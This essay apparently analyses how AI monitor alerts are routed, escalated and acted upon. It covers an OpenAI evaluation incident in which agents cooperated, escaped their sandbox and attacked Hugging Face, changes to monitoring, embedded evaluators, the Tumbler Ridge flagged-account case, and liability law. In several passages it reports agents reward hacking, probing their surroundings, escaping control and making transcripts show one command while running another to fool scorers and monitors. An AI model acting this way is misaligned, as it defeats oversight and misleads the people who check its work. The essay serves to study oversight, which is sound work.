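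The support is limited because the warning signs look clearer now than they did then. The first message on the board was a request for a missing file. OpenAI describes *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a good score by cheating, as common in training and testing, so staff probably saw a lot of odd behaviour that led to nothing. Its reports do not give a figure, so it is hard to judge whether the advice on 27 June was careless or a reasonable call that turned out badly.

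Stopping the run might not have prevented the attack. Responders interrupted the tests on 5 July, but agents escaped through a different flaw soon after the tests resumed. The model mainly responsible had also trained while the message board and internet access were available. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for probing its surroundings in unintended ways, and stopping one evaluation would not have undone that training.

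The information from May and June would probably have been most useful to whoever approved the restart on 7 July. If that person had known that agents had cooperated for weeks, they might have kept the tests offline until OpenAI could monitor them. Companies should therefore send a record of earlier alerts to the people who can restart a system as well as to those who can stop it.

One incident also cannot show how often alerts fail this way. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general has filed a lawsuit alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 at OpenAI that showed a "loss of control". If the case produces evidence about the other 79, researchers could check whether staff received warnings about those too.

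### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's two reports of 26 August 2026 describe changes to its monitoring and incident response. Some had already taken effect, while others were plans or unfinished tools.

| Problem in the incident | Change | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No chain-of-thought monitor on the evaluations | OpenAI requires one whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations | In force |
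| Staff saw a serious alert and let the run continue | Staff paged about the most severe alerts may end the experiment, and must normally pause it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In force |
| The team's observation in May did not reach incident leaders | A procedure for assessing and escalating misbehaviour that monitors or employees detect | In preparation |
| Unclear authority | Rules on who may pause or end activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart | In preparation |
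| Slow and incomplete shutdown | A tool that halts evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or test | In development |
| Staff may not answer a page | Automatic termination if nobody responds within a short time | In development |

The second change gives paged staff the authority to make decisions and changes the default from continuing a run to pausing it. On 27 June, responders established that the activity was real, but the run continued. Under the new rule, the same finding should lead to a pause.

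The rule might not have applied, because OpenAI attaches it to the most severe alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors, and the alert on 27 June came from a network security tool. The planned escalation procedure would set severity levels for security signals as well as for model behaviour. Until OpenAI finishes it, the 30-minute deadline might not apply when only the older tools detect an agent's misbehaviour.

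OpenAI claims that if its current monitor had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it probably overstates how well the monitor would have done, because OpenAI acknowledges that it used hindsight from reviewing the transcripts to make its monitors better at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved. A page would also only have given someone the chance to act, which staff had already had on 27 June.

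The agents' records may not always be reliable either. METR found that some agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained small tests of this trick. The agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. But the trick could also mislead a monitor that reads the same transcripts, whatever the agents' purpose, so it is sensible of OpenAI to add separate sensors on the machines themselves.

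The escalation procedure is the important change for people in the late-May team's position. OpenAI promises that staff will assess and escalate an employee's report "appropriately", but its published plan sets no deadline for a response. A monitor's most severe alerts wake people at night and start a 30-minute countdown. An employee who notices the same behaviour should be able to start the same countdown.

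OpenAI's eventual aim is to automatically shut down any run with a severe problem. Someone would still have to decide whether to restart it, and whoever made that decision in July did not know about the earlier warnings.

OpenAI could show whether its changes work by publishing the number of severe alerts, how long staff took to respond to them, how often staff paused a run, and how many pauses turned out to be unnecessary. It published comparable figures for its coding-agent monitor in March.

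### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. These *embedded evaluators* would be outside each company's chain of command, so they could see its monitor alerts but, by design, not act on them.

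The companies have since announced terms for several groups. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's three tiers of access. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has published the most detailed terms of its work at OpenAI, and the blogger thezvi reproduces them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

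| Arrangement | What the evaluators may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than the first tier | Their findings, with redactions they may dispute publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | As in the second tier |
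| OpenAI (Apollo Research) | Selected models and training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviours | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops and office space. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how Anthropic builds its models. The ban on customer data probably keeps them from reading most alerts about users, such as the one OpenAI received about a ChatGPT account (discussed in the next section). They are better placed to examine alerts about the agents Anthropic uses internally.

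OpenAI gives each group the access its study needs. Apollo's team of six will spend four months there testing claims, including the claim that models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. METR will carry out two assessments covering alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. This work could provide the independent evidence about OpenAI's monitors that the investigation in July and August was not meant to gather. Thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that limiting access to what each study needs falls short of what Altman promised.

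### Whether evaluators can stop anything

The rights that Reuters and Apollo describe cover access and publication, but not the power to pause a run or the right to an answer when an evaluator objects to one. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison holds for access, but a bank inspector works for an agency that can order the bank to change what it is doing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which watches live data from damaged reactors, has a similar power in reserve, whereas METR is a nonprofit that can only publish.

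AI agents act much faster than evaluators can publish. METR and Redwood's report on Hugging Face appeared 44 days after the attack ended, which was quick for an investigation of that size. An evaluator who learned of a dangerous run in progress would have to persuade a company employee to stop it. Her right to publish might help, because the employee would know she could reveal that he ignored her, but only if he takes her seriously before the damage is done.

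Embedded evaluators are much better suited to finding patterns and serving as witnesses than to catching a single dangerous run. The Hugging Face investigation gives some idea of what they can add. METR's researchers had no authority over OpenAI, but the company had reason to answer them. After METR pointed out gaps in the data it had received, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them a far more complete set of transcripts, which led them to revise and expand their findings considerably.

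### Whom evaluators may tell

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI sought strict control in early October over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared losing trade secrets. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports. Anthropic's terms with METR, announced about a week later, were much more open than the earlier reporting suggested.

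Redaction remains a problem because the details that show a model is dangerous may also be valuable to a competitor. Apollo's terms deal with this fairly well. OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. METR may likewise dispute Anthropic's redactions in public, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

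Apollo may publish what OpenAI's staff tell it only if the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This could seriously restrict reporting on alerts, because a log can show that a monitor flagged an agent and that nobody stopped it, but often only the people on duty can explain why. An outsider investigating the advice of 27 June would need to ask the people who gave it.

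Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. Staff could stay quiet even if that belief is mistaken, so companies need to tell them plainly what they may share. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

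Evaluators have their own reasons to limit what they publish. METR admits that while editing its report on Hugging Face, it knew a harsh account might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. It stands by its conclusions but says this concern affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction.

Money could add to the pressure, because Anthropic will pay Faculty directly for its work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, the consultancy that owns Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

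None of the published terms explains what an evaluator should do about an alert that cannot wait for a report. A company could fix this by giving evaluators a right to escalate, while keeping every decision about its own systems, including whether to halt them. It could name a senior employee who must answer an evaluator's urgent objection within, say, 30 minutes, and record the answer where the evaluator can later cite it.

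## A contested case: the ChatGPT account flagged before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

An overseer with a right to escalate will get an answer, but the answer may be no. OpenAI staff may have received that answer in June 2025, when the company discussed whether to tell Canadian police about a ChatGPT user whose account a monitor had flagged. About eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Lawsuits allege that the staff who reviewed the account wanted to warn the police and that others at the company overruled them. OpenAI disputes important parts of these allegations, and no court has yet tested the evidence.

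### From the flag to the shooting

OpenAI has confirmed most of the sequence. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that an automated system detected the account and human reviewers then examined it. They considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the case warranted telling the police. OpenAI banned the account that month but did not tell the police.

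The Wall Street Journal revealed the internal debate in *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Its unnamed sources said that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages might point to real violence and urged leaders to alert the police, but the leaders decided against it. CP24 (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed staff had considered a referral and concluded that the chats did not warrant one.

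The user got around the ban by opening a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but O'Leary admits that the company found this account only after the shooter's name became public. The June flag is therefore the only warning that OpenAI's staff are known to have had.

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* reports that around two dozen people were injured.

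OpenAI's staff could end the user's access to an account, and did. But only someone outside the company, such as the police, could have intervened in Tumbler Ridge. The dispute is about who had the authority to report the user, and why that person chose not to.

### Who made the decision

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team concluded that the chats "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The complaints filed in September also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and political relationships, overruled the recommendation.

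In one of those complaints, the plaintiffs claim "on information and belief" that the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision, and that Sam Altman approved it. The legal phrase means that they believe this but do not know it first-hand.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that Lehane had no part in the original decision and that the investigators do not report to Lehane. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that they define and apply the standards for referrals.

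| Question | What OpenAI has confirmed | What the complaints allege | What OpenAI denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the reviewers want? | Staff considered telling the police | The investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police | Kwon's remarks to NPR include no specific denial of the recommendation |
| Who decided? | Staff concluded that the chats did not warrant a referral | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval | That Lehane took part |
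| Why was there no referral? | The company saw no credible and imminent planning | Executives put the company's image ahead of safety | That politics or public relations played a part |

If the complaints are right, the investigators could take the case to someone with the authority to decide and get an answer, but they could not call the police themselves. That gave them more authority than the safety reviewer whose note nobody has to answer, but not enough to ensure that the police were called.

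Kwon's description suggests that the investigators and lawyers may instead have made the decision together and disagreed about it. In that case, the people who knew about the danger also had the authority to report it, and any failure was in their judgement or in the standard they applied. The Journal's account fits either version, because the "leaders" in it could be the heads of the investigations team or the company's top executives.

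The difference also affects whom people blame. Fortune (2026) retells the Journal's report as a decision by the dozen staffers, which would make the reviewers who wanted to call the police partly responsible for the failure to call. Kwon, while defending his staff, said they go to work knowing that a decision they make could stay with them for life. If some of them only made a recommendation that others rejected, his description makes them responsible for a decision they didn't control, and they would have good reason to feel moral distress.

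So far, the lawsuits have not turned the reviewers into a moral crumple zone. The plaintiffs are suing OpenAI and Altman, and they present the reviewers as having been right. A record that a reviewer knew about a danger can therefore protect her if it also shows that she objected. An employee who had read the same chats and said nothing could expect less sympathy.

### Credible but not imminent

*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes OpenAI's standard for a referral in June 2025 as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The complaints allege that the investigators judged the threat credible. Even if they did, whoever decided on the referral could have concluded in good faith that an attack was not imminent. That allegation and OpenAI's explanation may therefore both be true.

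The attack was about eight months away. But a company that waits for a threat to become imminent has to keep watching the user, and OpenAI's ban made that harder. Once the user moved to a second account that OpenAI did not connect with the first, nobody at the company could tell whether the danger was growing.

O'Leary defends a high threshold on privacy grounds, since most people use ChatGPT responsibly. According to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*, the families' lawyers claim OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". OpenAI has not confirmed that this was its motive.

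Reporting too many people would still do harm, whatever OpenAI's motive was. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers judged 2,000 users a year to be credible threats and four of them went on to attack someone. If OpenAI reported all 2,000, the police would have 500 people to look into for each attacker. Some of the other 499 might have been writing fiction or venting anger, and could be visited by police because of a private conversation.

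Geist, a law professor, argues for more transparency from AI companies rather than more reports to the police. QOSHE's *OpenAI’s safety pledges in the wake of Tumbler Ridge aren’t AI regulation* (2026) describes the company's promises after the shooting as surveillance. These are good reasons not to let every worried reader of an alert call the police, but weaker reasons to keep the reviewers' advice from the person who decides, because advice given inside the company exposes the user much less.

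### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to consider the risk imminent, and specialists in mental health and behaviour help staff assess difficult cases. O’Leary writes that the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under these criteria. She also promises a direct contact with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

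OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process as it stood in April. Trained reviewers read a flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, find a violation or escalate it. OpenAI investigates cases that may involve serious real-world harm more deeply and rates the risk against structured criteria. It notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk.

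These changes affect what counts as dangerous and who gives advice, but they do much less to settle who has authority. In the post, OpenAI does not say who makes the final decision or give reviewers who disagree a way to appeal. If the complaints are right about June 2025, a similar disagreement over a case near the new threshold could end the same way today.

The looser standard may have been in force before the attack. In her letter of 26 February 2026, 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" earlier. Global News asked OpenAI for the exact date of the changes.

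If the new standard did come first, rechecking old flags might have led OpenAI to refer the account before the shooting, even without a new alert or new information about the user. But O'Leary made her statement knowing how the case had ended, and staff applying the new criteria in, say, December might have been less sure.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later announced that Altman had agreed to review previously flagged cases under the new standards. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this. A company should review previously flagged cases whenever it lowers a threshold. Reviewers could help by naming the closed cases that still worry them, which requires no authority over the final decision.

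### How the lawsuits use the flag

The plaintiffs all rely on the internal flag to argue that OpenAI knew about the danger, but they draw different conclusions from it.

| Plaintiffs | Filed in California | How they use the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Families of seven people killed or injured | April 2026 | OpenAI's own system had flagged "gun violence activity and planning", so the company knew enough to warn the police |
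| Thirty people present at the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal | Early September 2026 | Trained investigators recognised the threat, and executives with other priorities overruled them |
| The province of British Columbia and the local school district | 21 September 2026 | The harm was "not just foreseeable but known", and OpenAI should pay for its effects on the community |

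British Columbia accuses OpenAI of negligence, of aiding and abetting a mass shooting and of selling a defective product, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The province asserts in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". It is seeking money for a new school and other costs, and a court order to prevent a repeat.

The number of lawsuits can make the evidence look stronger than it is. British Columbia also alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, but it bases this claim on the whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. The allegation therefore does not independently confirm the Journal's evidence.

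OpenAI first responded in court with dozens of motions arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear the victims' and families' claims, because the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Gulf News points out that a Canadian court would probably award much less money.

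The internal review matters to this argument too. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, defended suing in California on the grounds that "the decision not to report happened in California". In a later filing, the province argued that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's records of its review, is in the United States (reported on 9 November in Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

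As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the motions. A ruling on where to hear the cases would not establish what the reviewers recommended or whether OpenAI had a legal duty to warn anyone.

### What the reviewers' knowledge achieved

The reviewers' knowledge of the flagged chats did not prevent the shooting. If the complaints are accurate, the investigators noticed the danger and were willing to speak up, and the company still did not call the police.

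The employees' knowledge had more effect after the shooting. OpenAI contacted the police then, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, so investigators would have learned about the account without whistleblowers. The Journal's sources disclosed that some employees had wanted to contact the police eight months earlier. Within days of that disclosure, Canadian ministers had summoned OpenAI's executives and O’Leary had written her letter. In April, Altman apologised to the town. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

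The case supports the argument that several people should know about a serious alert. If a single manager had read the flag and closed the case, the public might never have heard that anyone at OpenAI disagreed. But the dozen employees who debated the account were considering what to do about it, so the case gives little reason to send such alerts to people with no task to perform, especially when the alerts contain a user's private conversations.

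It is much less certain that giving the reviewers authority would have saved anyone. The Journal reported that *some* of the dozen wanted to alert the police. If any one of them could have referred the account to the police, someone probably would have, but a majority vote might still not have led to a referral. Even after a referral, the outcome would have depended on what the police found and what the law allowed them to do about it.

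Outsiders also cannot check whether the June chats justified a call. Sharma says OpenAI refused to show them to provincial officials. In September, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce information, including its chatbot's interactions with the shooter. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

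Even the full chats would cover only one user, whom the public knows about because she killed people. Reviewers may have wanted to report many other users whom the company did not report and who never hurt anyone. Some of the referrals the company did make may also have led the police to nothing. Without information about those cases, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's reviewers are better judges of danger than the people who can overrule them.

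O'Leary's letter commits OpenAI to working with Canada on transparency about its referrals to the police. The company could begin by publishing how many referrals its reviewers recommend each year and how many of those it rejects.

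## Law: liability for showing, ignoring and withholding alerts

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs will have to persuade a court that OpenAI had a legal duty to act on a flag its staff had read. No published ruling seems to settle who is liable when the person who reads an AI monitor's alert has no authority to act on it. Lawyers therefore have to reason from older rules about stockbrokers, company directors, therapists and manufacturers, and from new AI statutes that only partly apply so far.

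These rules distinguish between the overseer, the organisation that uses the AI system and the system's developer. (A company whose staff use agents it developed is both user and developer.) Liability also depends on whether someone ignored the alert, withheld it, or showed it to a person who could not act on it.

### What the overseer risks by knowing

In American law, a person who merely knows about a danger usually has no duty to prevent it. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential 1965 summary of the law on civil wrongs, states this rule in section 314. Someone harmed by the agent that left its sandbox would therefore have a weak claim against the safety reviewer if she only opened the alert. The victim would probably sue her employer anyway, since it has more money and is generally liable for mistakes its staff make at work.

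Some countries are stricter. Under section 138 of Germany's criminal code, anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder in time to prevent it must tell the authorities or the intended victim. A reviewer in Berlin who read a user's convincing plans to kill someone could have this duty whatever her position in the company. She would be able to fulfil it, because anyone can call the police.

Financial regulators have dealt more directly with employees who learn of misconduct they cannot stop alone. In April 1991 Paul Mozer, who ran the government trading desk at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, admitted to his supervisor, John Meriwether, that he had submitted a false bid of $3.15 billion in an auction of US Treasury notes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes what followed in *In the Matter of John H. Gutfreund* (1992).

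Meriwether told the firm's president, Thomas Strauss, the same day. Within a week they had also discussed it with the chairman, John Gutfreund, and the chief legal officer, Donald Feuerstein, who thought the bid was a crime and wanted to report it to the government. Each of the four assumed somebody else would investigate Mozer and restrict his trading. Nobody did for almost three months, and Mozer submitted false bids in two more auctions. This is a documented case of the diffusion of responsibility that Gaube and colleagues only predicted for their hiring tool.

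Meriwether believed he could recommend disciplining Mozer but had no authority to discipline him alone. The SEC approved of his promptly reporting the matter to his superiors, but found that, as Mozer's direct supervisor, he still had to act until someone told him not to. He settled without admitting or denying the findings, paid $50,000 and accepted a three-month suspension. A person with real authority therefore still has a duty to use it after escalating a problem.

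Feuerstein had not been Mozer's supervisor. The SEC did not charge him, but used his conduct to explain when a lawyer or compliance officer legally becomes a "supervisor". The test is whether the person has the "requisite degree of responsibility, ability or authority to affect the conduct" of the employee. Because of the "or", influence may be enough without formal power. Salomon's managers had brought Feuerstein in to help shape their response and had relied on his recommendations in earlier cases. The SEC concluded that someone in his position could not remain a "mere bystander". If management failed to act, he should have considered going to the board, resigning or telling regulators.

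By analogy, a reviewer has too little influence over the research team to count as its supervisor if nobody answers her notes, but she is closer to Feuerstein's position if her objections usually lead to a pause. An effective right to escalate therefore makes her more useful but also somewhat more exposed to liability. That seems fair, since her liability would grow with her influence, but an employer should explain the risk before she takes the job.

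The analogy is limited because the SEC's test applies to American securities firms and came from a settlement and an accompanying report rather than a contested trial. The test is also hard to apply in advance. In a later case described by the law firm Kelley Drye, an administrative judge found that a brokerage's general counsel had supervised a broker who did not report to him, but had acted reasonably. The SEC dismissed that case in 2012. *The Time Has Come To Reconsider The Gutfreund Standard* (2012) argues that the test has failed to make the law clear and that control should decide who is a supervisor.

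FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms under the SEC's oversight, has moved towards that view. Its *Regulatory Notice 22-10*, from March 2022, describes a chief compliance officer's role as advisory. FINRA will charge a compliance chief with failing to supervise only if the firm gave them supervisory responsibility and they failed to carry it out reasonably. It brought nearly 440 actions over supervisory failures from 2018 to 2021 and charged compliance chiefs in 28 of them. Only ten of the 28 involved a compliance chief who was not also the firm's chief executive or president.

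However, a firm can give someone supervisory responsibility without putting it in writing. FINRA's examples include asking a compliance officer to review trading in customers' accounts when the need arises, which is similar to asking someone to review alerts. Once an officer has this responsibility, knowing about several red flags and doing nothing counts in favour of charging them. Factors against a charge include too few staff, confusingly shared duties and a good-faith attempt to escalate the problem. An AI company that adopted the same factors would have to consider what its reviewers could do before blaming them.

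### The driver who got no useful warning

Rafaela Vasquez, a test driver for Uber's self-driving cars, was in nearly the opposite position to the safety reviewer, because she could take over at any moment by braking or steering but received no useful alert. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, her modified Volvo was under computer control when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

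The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not predict her path. It did not classify the situation as an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

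Uber had programmed the car to hold off braking for one second at that point, in case the emergency was a false alarm, and to give the driver no alert during that second. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking for when Uber's system was driving.

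The NTSB's first account, *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, described the system as "not designed to alert the operator". The final report corrects this by recording an alert 0.2 seconds before the collision, which is hardly better than none. If the alert had come a second earlier, Vasquez might still have hit Herzberg, but perhaps at a lower speed.

Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed the case against Uber, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Her short letter gives no reasons. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2023).

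The missing alert does not make Vasquez blameless. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone, though she told investigators she had been looking at the driving system's screen. It also found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Her job was to watch the road, so she did not depend on an alert to see the danger.

But the NTSB also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation tends to produce. Only Vasquez, who was at the wheel, received a criminal sentence, which fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided how far the lack of a timely alert should excuse her.

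Overseers who can only read alerts have little reason to fear a similar prosecution, because Vasquez had a brake pedal and a duty to use it. The case is a stronger warning to overseers with authority to act. Even if a company fails to send them an alert, they may be held responsible for a danger they could have noticed some other way.

### How an alert becomes the organisation's knowledge

An organisation can know something in law even if nobody in charge does. American law generally attributes to a company the facts its employees know, if they matter to the employees' duties (*Restatement (Third) of Agency*, 2006, section 5.03). The safety reviewer's duty is to read alerts, so when she opens one about the runaway agent, her employer may count as knowing about it, though the people who could halt the agent are unaware.

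A company that shows an alert to an overseer whose duties relate to it, but who has no authority to act on it, takes on the legal burden of knowing about the alert without any practical benefit. Sending a copy to someone with no related duties, such as an accountant on a general mailing list, is less likely to create that burden.

Showing that an organisation knew of a risk helps a plaintiff prove negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) because it shows that the organisation could foresee the harm, but it is not enough by itself. If only one alert in fifty is true, a company may reasonably investigate before it stops anything, and the monitor's record of false alerts is evidence in the company's favour. The brain-bleed experiments suggest, though, that jurors may find one correct alert more persuasive than many false ones.

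Who knew about an alert can affect whether a company owes punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. A California court can award them if the defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety. Under section 3294 of the state's Civil Code, a company is liable for them only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the wrongdoing, approved it or knowingly allowed it. An alert that only a junior reviewer saw would usually not meet this test. Plaintiffs in cases like Tumbler Ridge therefore have a reason to argue about which executives overruled the reviewers.

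### Red flags for directors and officers

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has the most developed law on what a company's leaders must do with warnings. According to Morris James' *Chancery Dismisses Oversight Claim Based on Board's Response to Red Flags*, shareholders can accuse directors of failing in their duty of oversight if the directors either made no effort to set up a system that would inform them of problems, or had such a system and consciously failed to respond to the "red flags" it produced.

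Until 2023 it was unclear whether the duty also applied to officers, the executives who run a company day to day. Shareholders of McDonald's had sued David Fairhurst, its global head of human resources, for allegedly ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. On 26 January 2023, Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed the claim to proceed in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*.

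LexPlug's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation Case Brief* summarises the rule as requiring officers to try in good faith to set up information systems within their own areas of responsibility, and to address red flags or report them upwards. An officer who lacks the authority to fix a problem can therefore meet the duty by reporting it to someone who has that authority. This resembles an escalation right, except that the officer is obliged to use it.

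The court nevertheless dismissed the shareholders' claims against the directors on 1 March 2023. According to JD Supra, the shareholders had not alleged enough to suggest that the directors responded to the red flags in bad faith. The court also dismissed the claim against Fairhurst, on procedural grounds. Its *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* explains that the shareholders had not first asked the board to sue him, so they needed to show that asking would have been futile.

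These duties offer victims limited help, because directors and officers owe them to the company, which receives any damages, and because bad faith is much harder to prove than carelessness. The duties also don't apply to the safety reviewer, who is not an officer. They affect alert routing mainly by giving leaders two reasons to want to receive serious alerts. A board risks a claim if it never arranges to hear about dangerous behaviour. If it does hear and makes a genuine effort to respond, it has a good defence to a claim that it ignored the warning, even if the effort fails.

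### A duty to warn people outside

When an alert suggests a user may hurt someone, the organisation also has to consider people it has never dealt with. The leading American case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. A student at Berkeley told a university psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he intended to kill a young woman who was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Moore's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine the student. No one warned Tarasoff or her parents, and the student killed her about two months later.

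The court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim if they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should conclude, that the patient presents a serious danger of violence. That might mean warning the victim or calling the police. The ruling allowed Tarasoff's parents to pursue their claim against the therapists, including Moore. State law protected the therapists from liability for failing to confine their patient, but not for failing to warn Tarasoff.

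This might worry an overseer, because Moore could still be sued for not giving a warning he had been free to give, even though he had reported the danger and a superior had blocked him. The campus police had also heard about the threat, but the court did not hold them to the same duty because they had no special relationship with either the student or Tarasoff.

No court appears to have decided whether an AI company has such a relationship with its users. A company could argue that a chatbot service is nothing like therapy and that its staff have never met its millions of users. A plaintiff could reply that some people confide in chatbots as they would in a therapist, and that trained staff had read and assessed the messages. California has also limited the original duty. Under section 43.92 of its Civil Code, first passed in 1985, a therapist is liable only if a patient has communicated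 a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Alerts about a user who describes shooting people without naming a target might often fail that test.

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a provider that hosts users' content to promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including a crime that is likely but has not yet happened. The Act has applied to services of all sizes since February 2024. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content.

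### What the developer must warn about

In American law, a developer can be liable for a product whose warnings are inadequate. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) counts a product as defective if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving them out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Under Section 10, a seller can also have a duty to warn about dangers it discovers after the sale. One condition for this duty is that the people who would receive the warning can act on it.

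In most American states, for example, a prescription drug manufacturer normally meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor who prescribes the drug, because the doctor can reduce the risk. The manufacturer may have to warn patients directly if it knows that no doctor will be able to reduce the risk.

Suppose a developer's monitor detects that an agent is deleting a hospital customer's records, and the developer emails a hospital clerk who cannot switch the agent off. By the reasoning of the 1998 Restatement, that email might not be an adequate warning. The developer would face less legal risk if its contract required each customer to name someone with the authority to stop the agent. But American courts still disagree about when software counts as a product, so a victim might have to rely on ordinary negligence.

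The EU has settled that question in its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers injury, certain property damage or a loss of private data can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. According to the directive's introductory text, a warning cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe.

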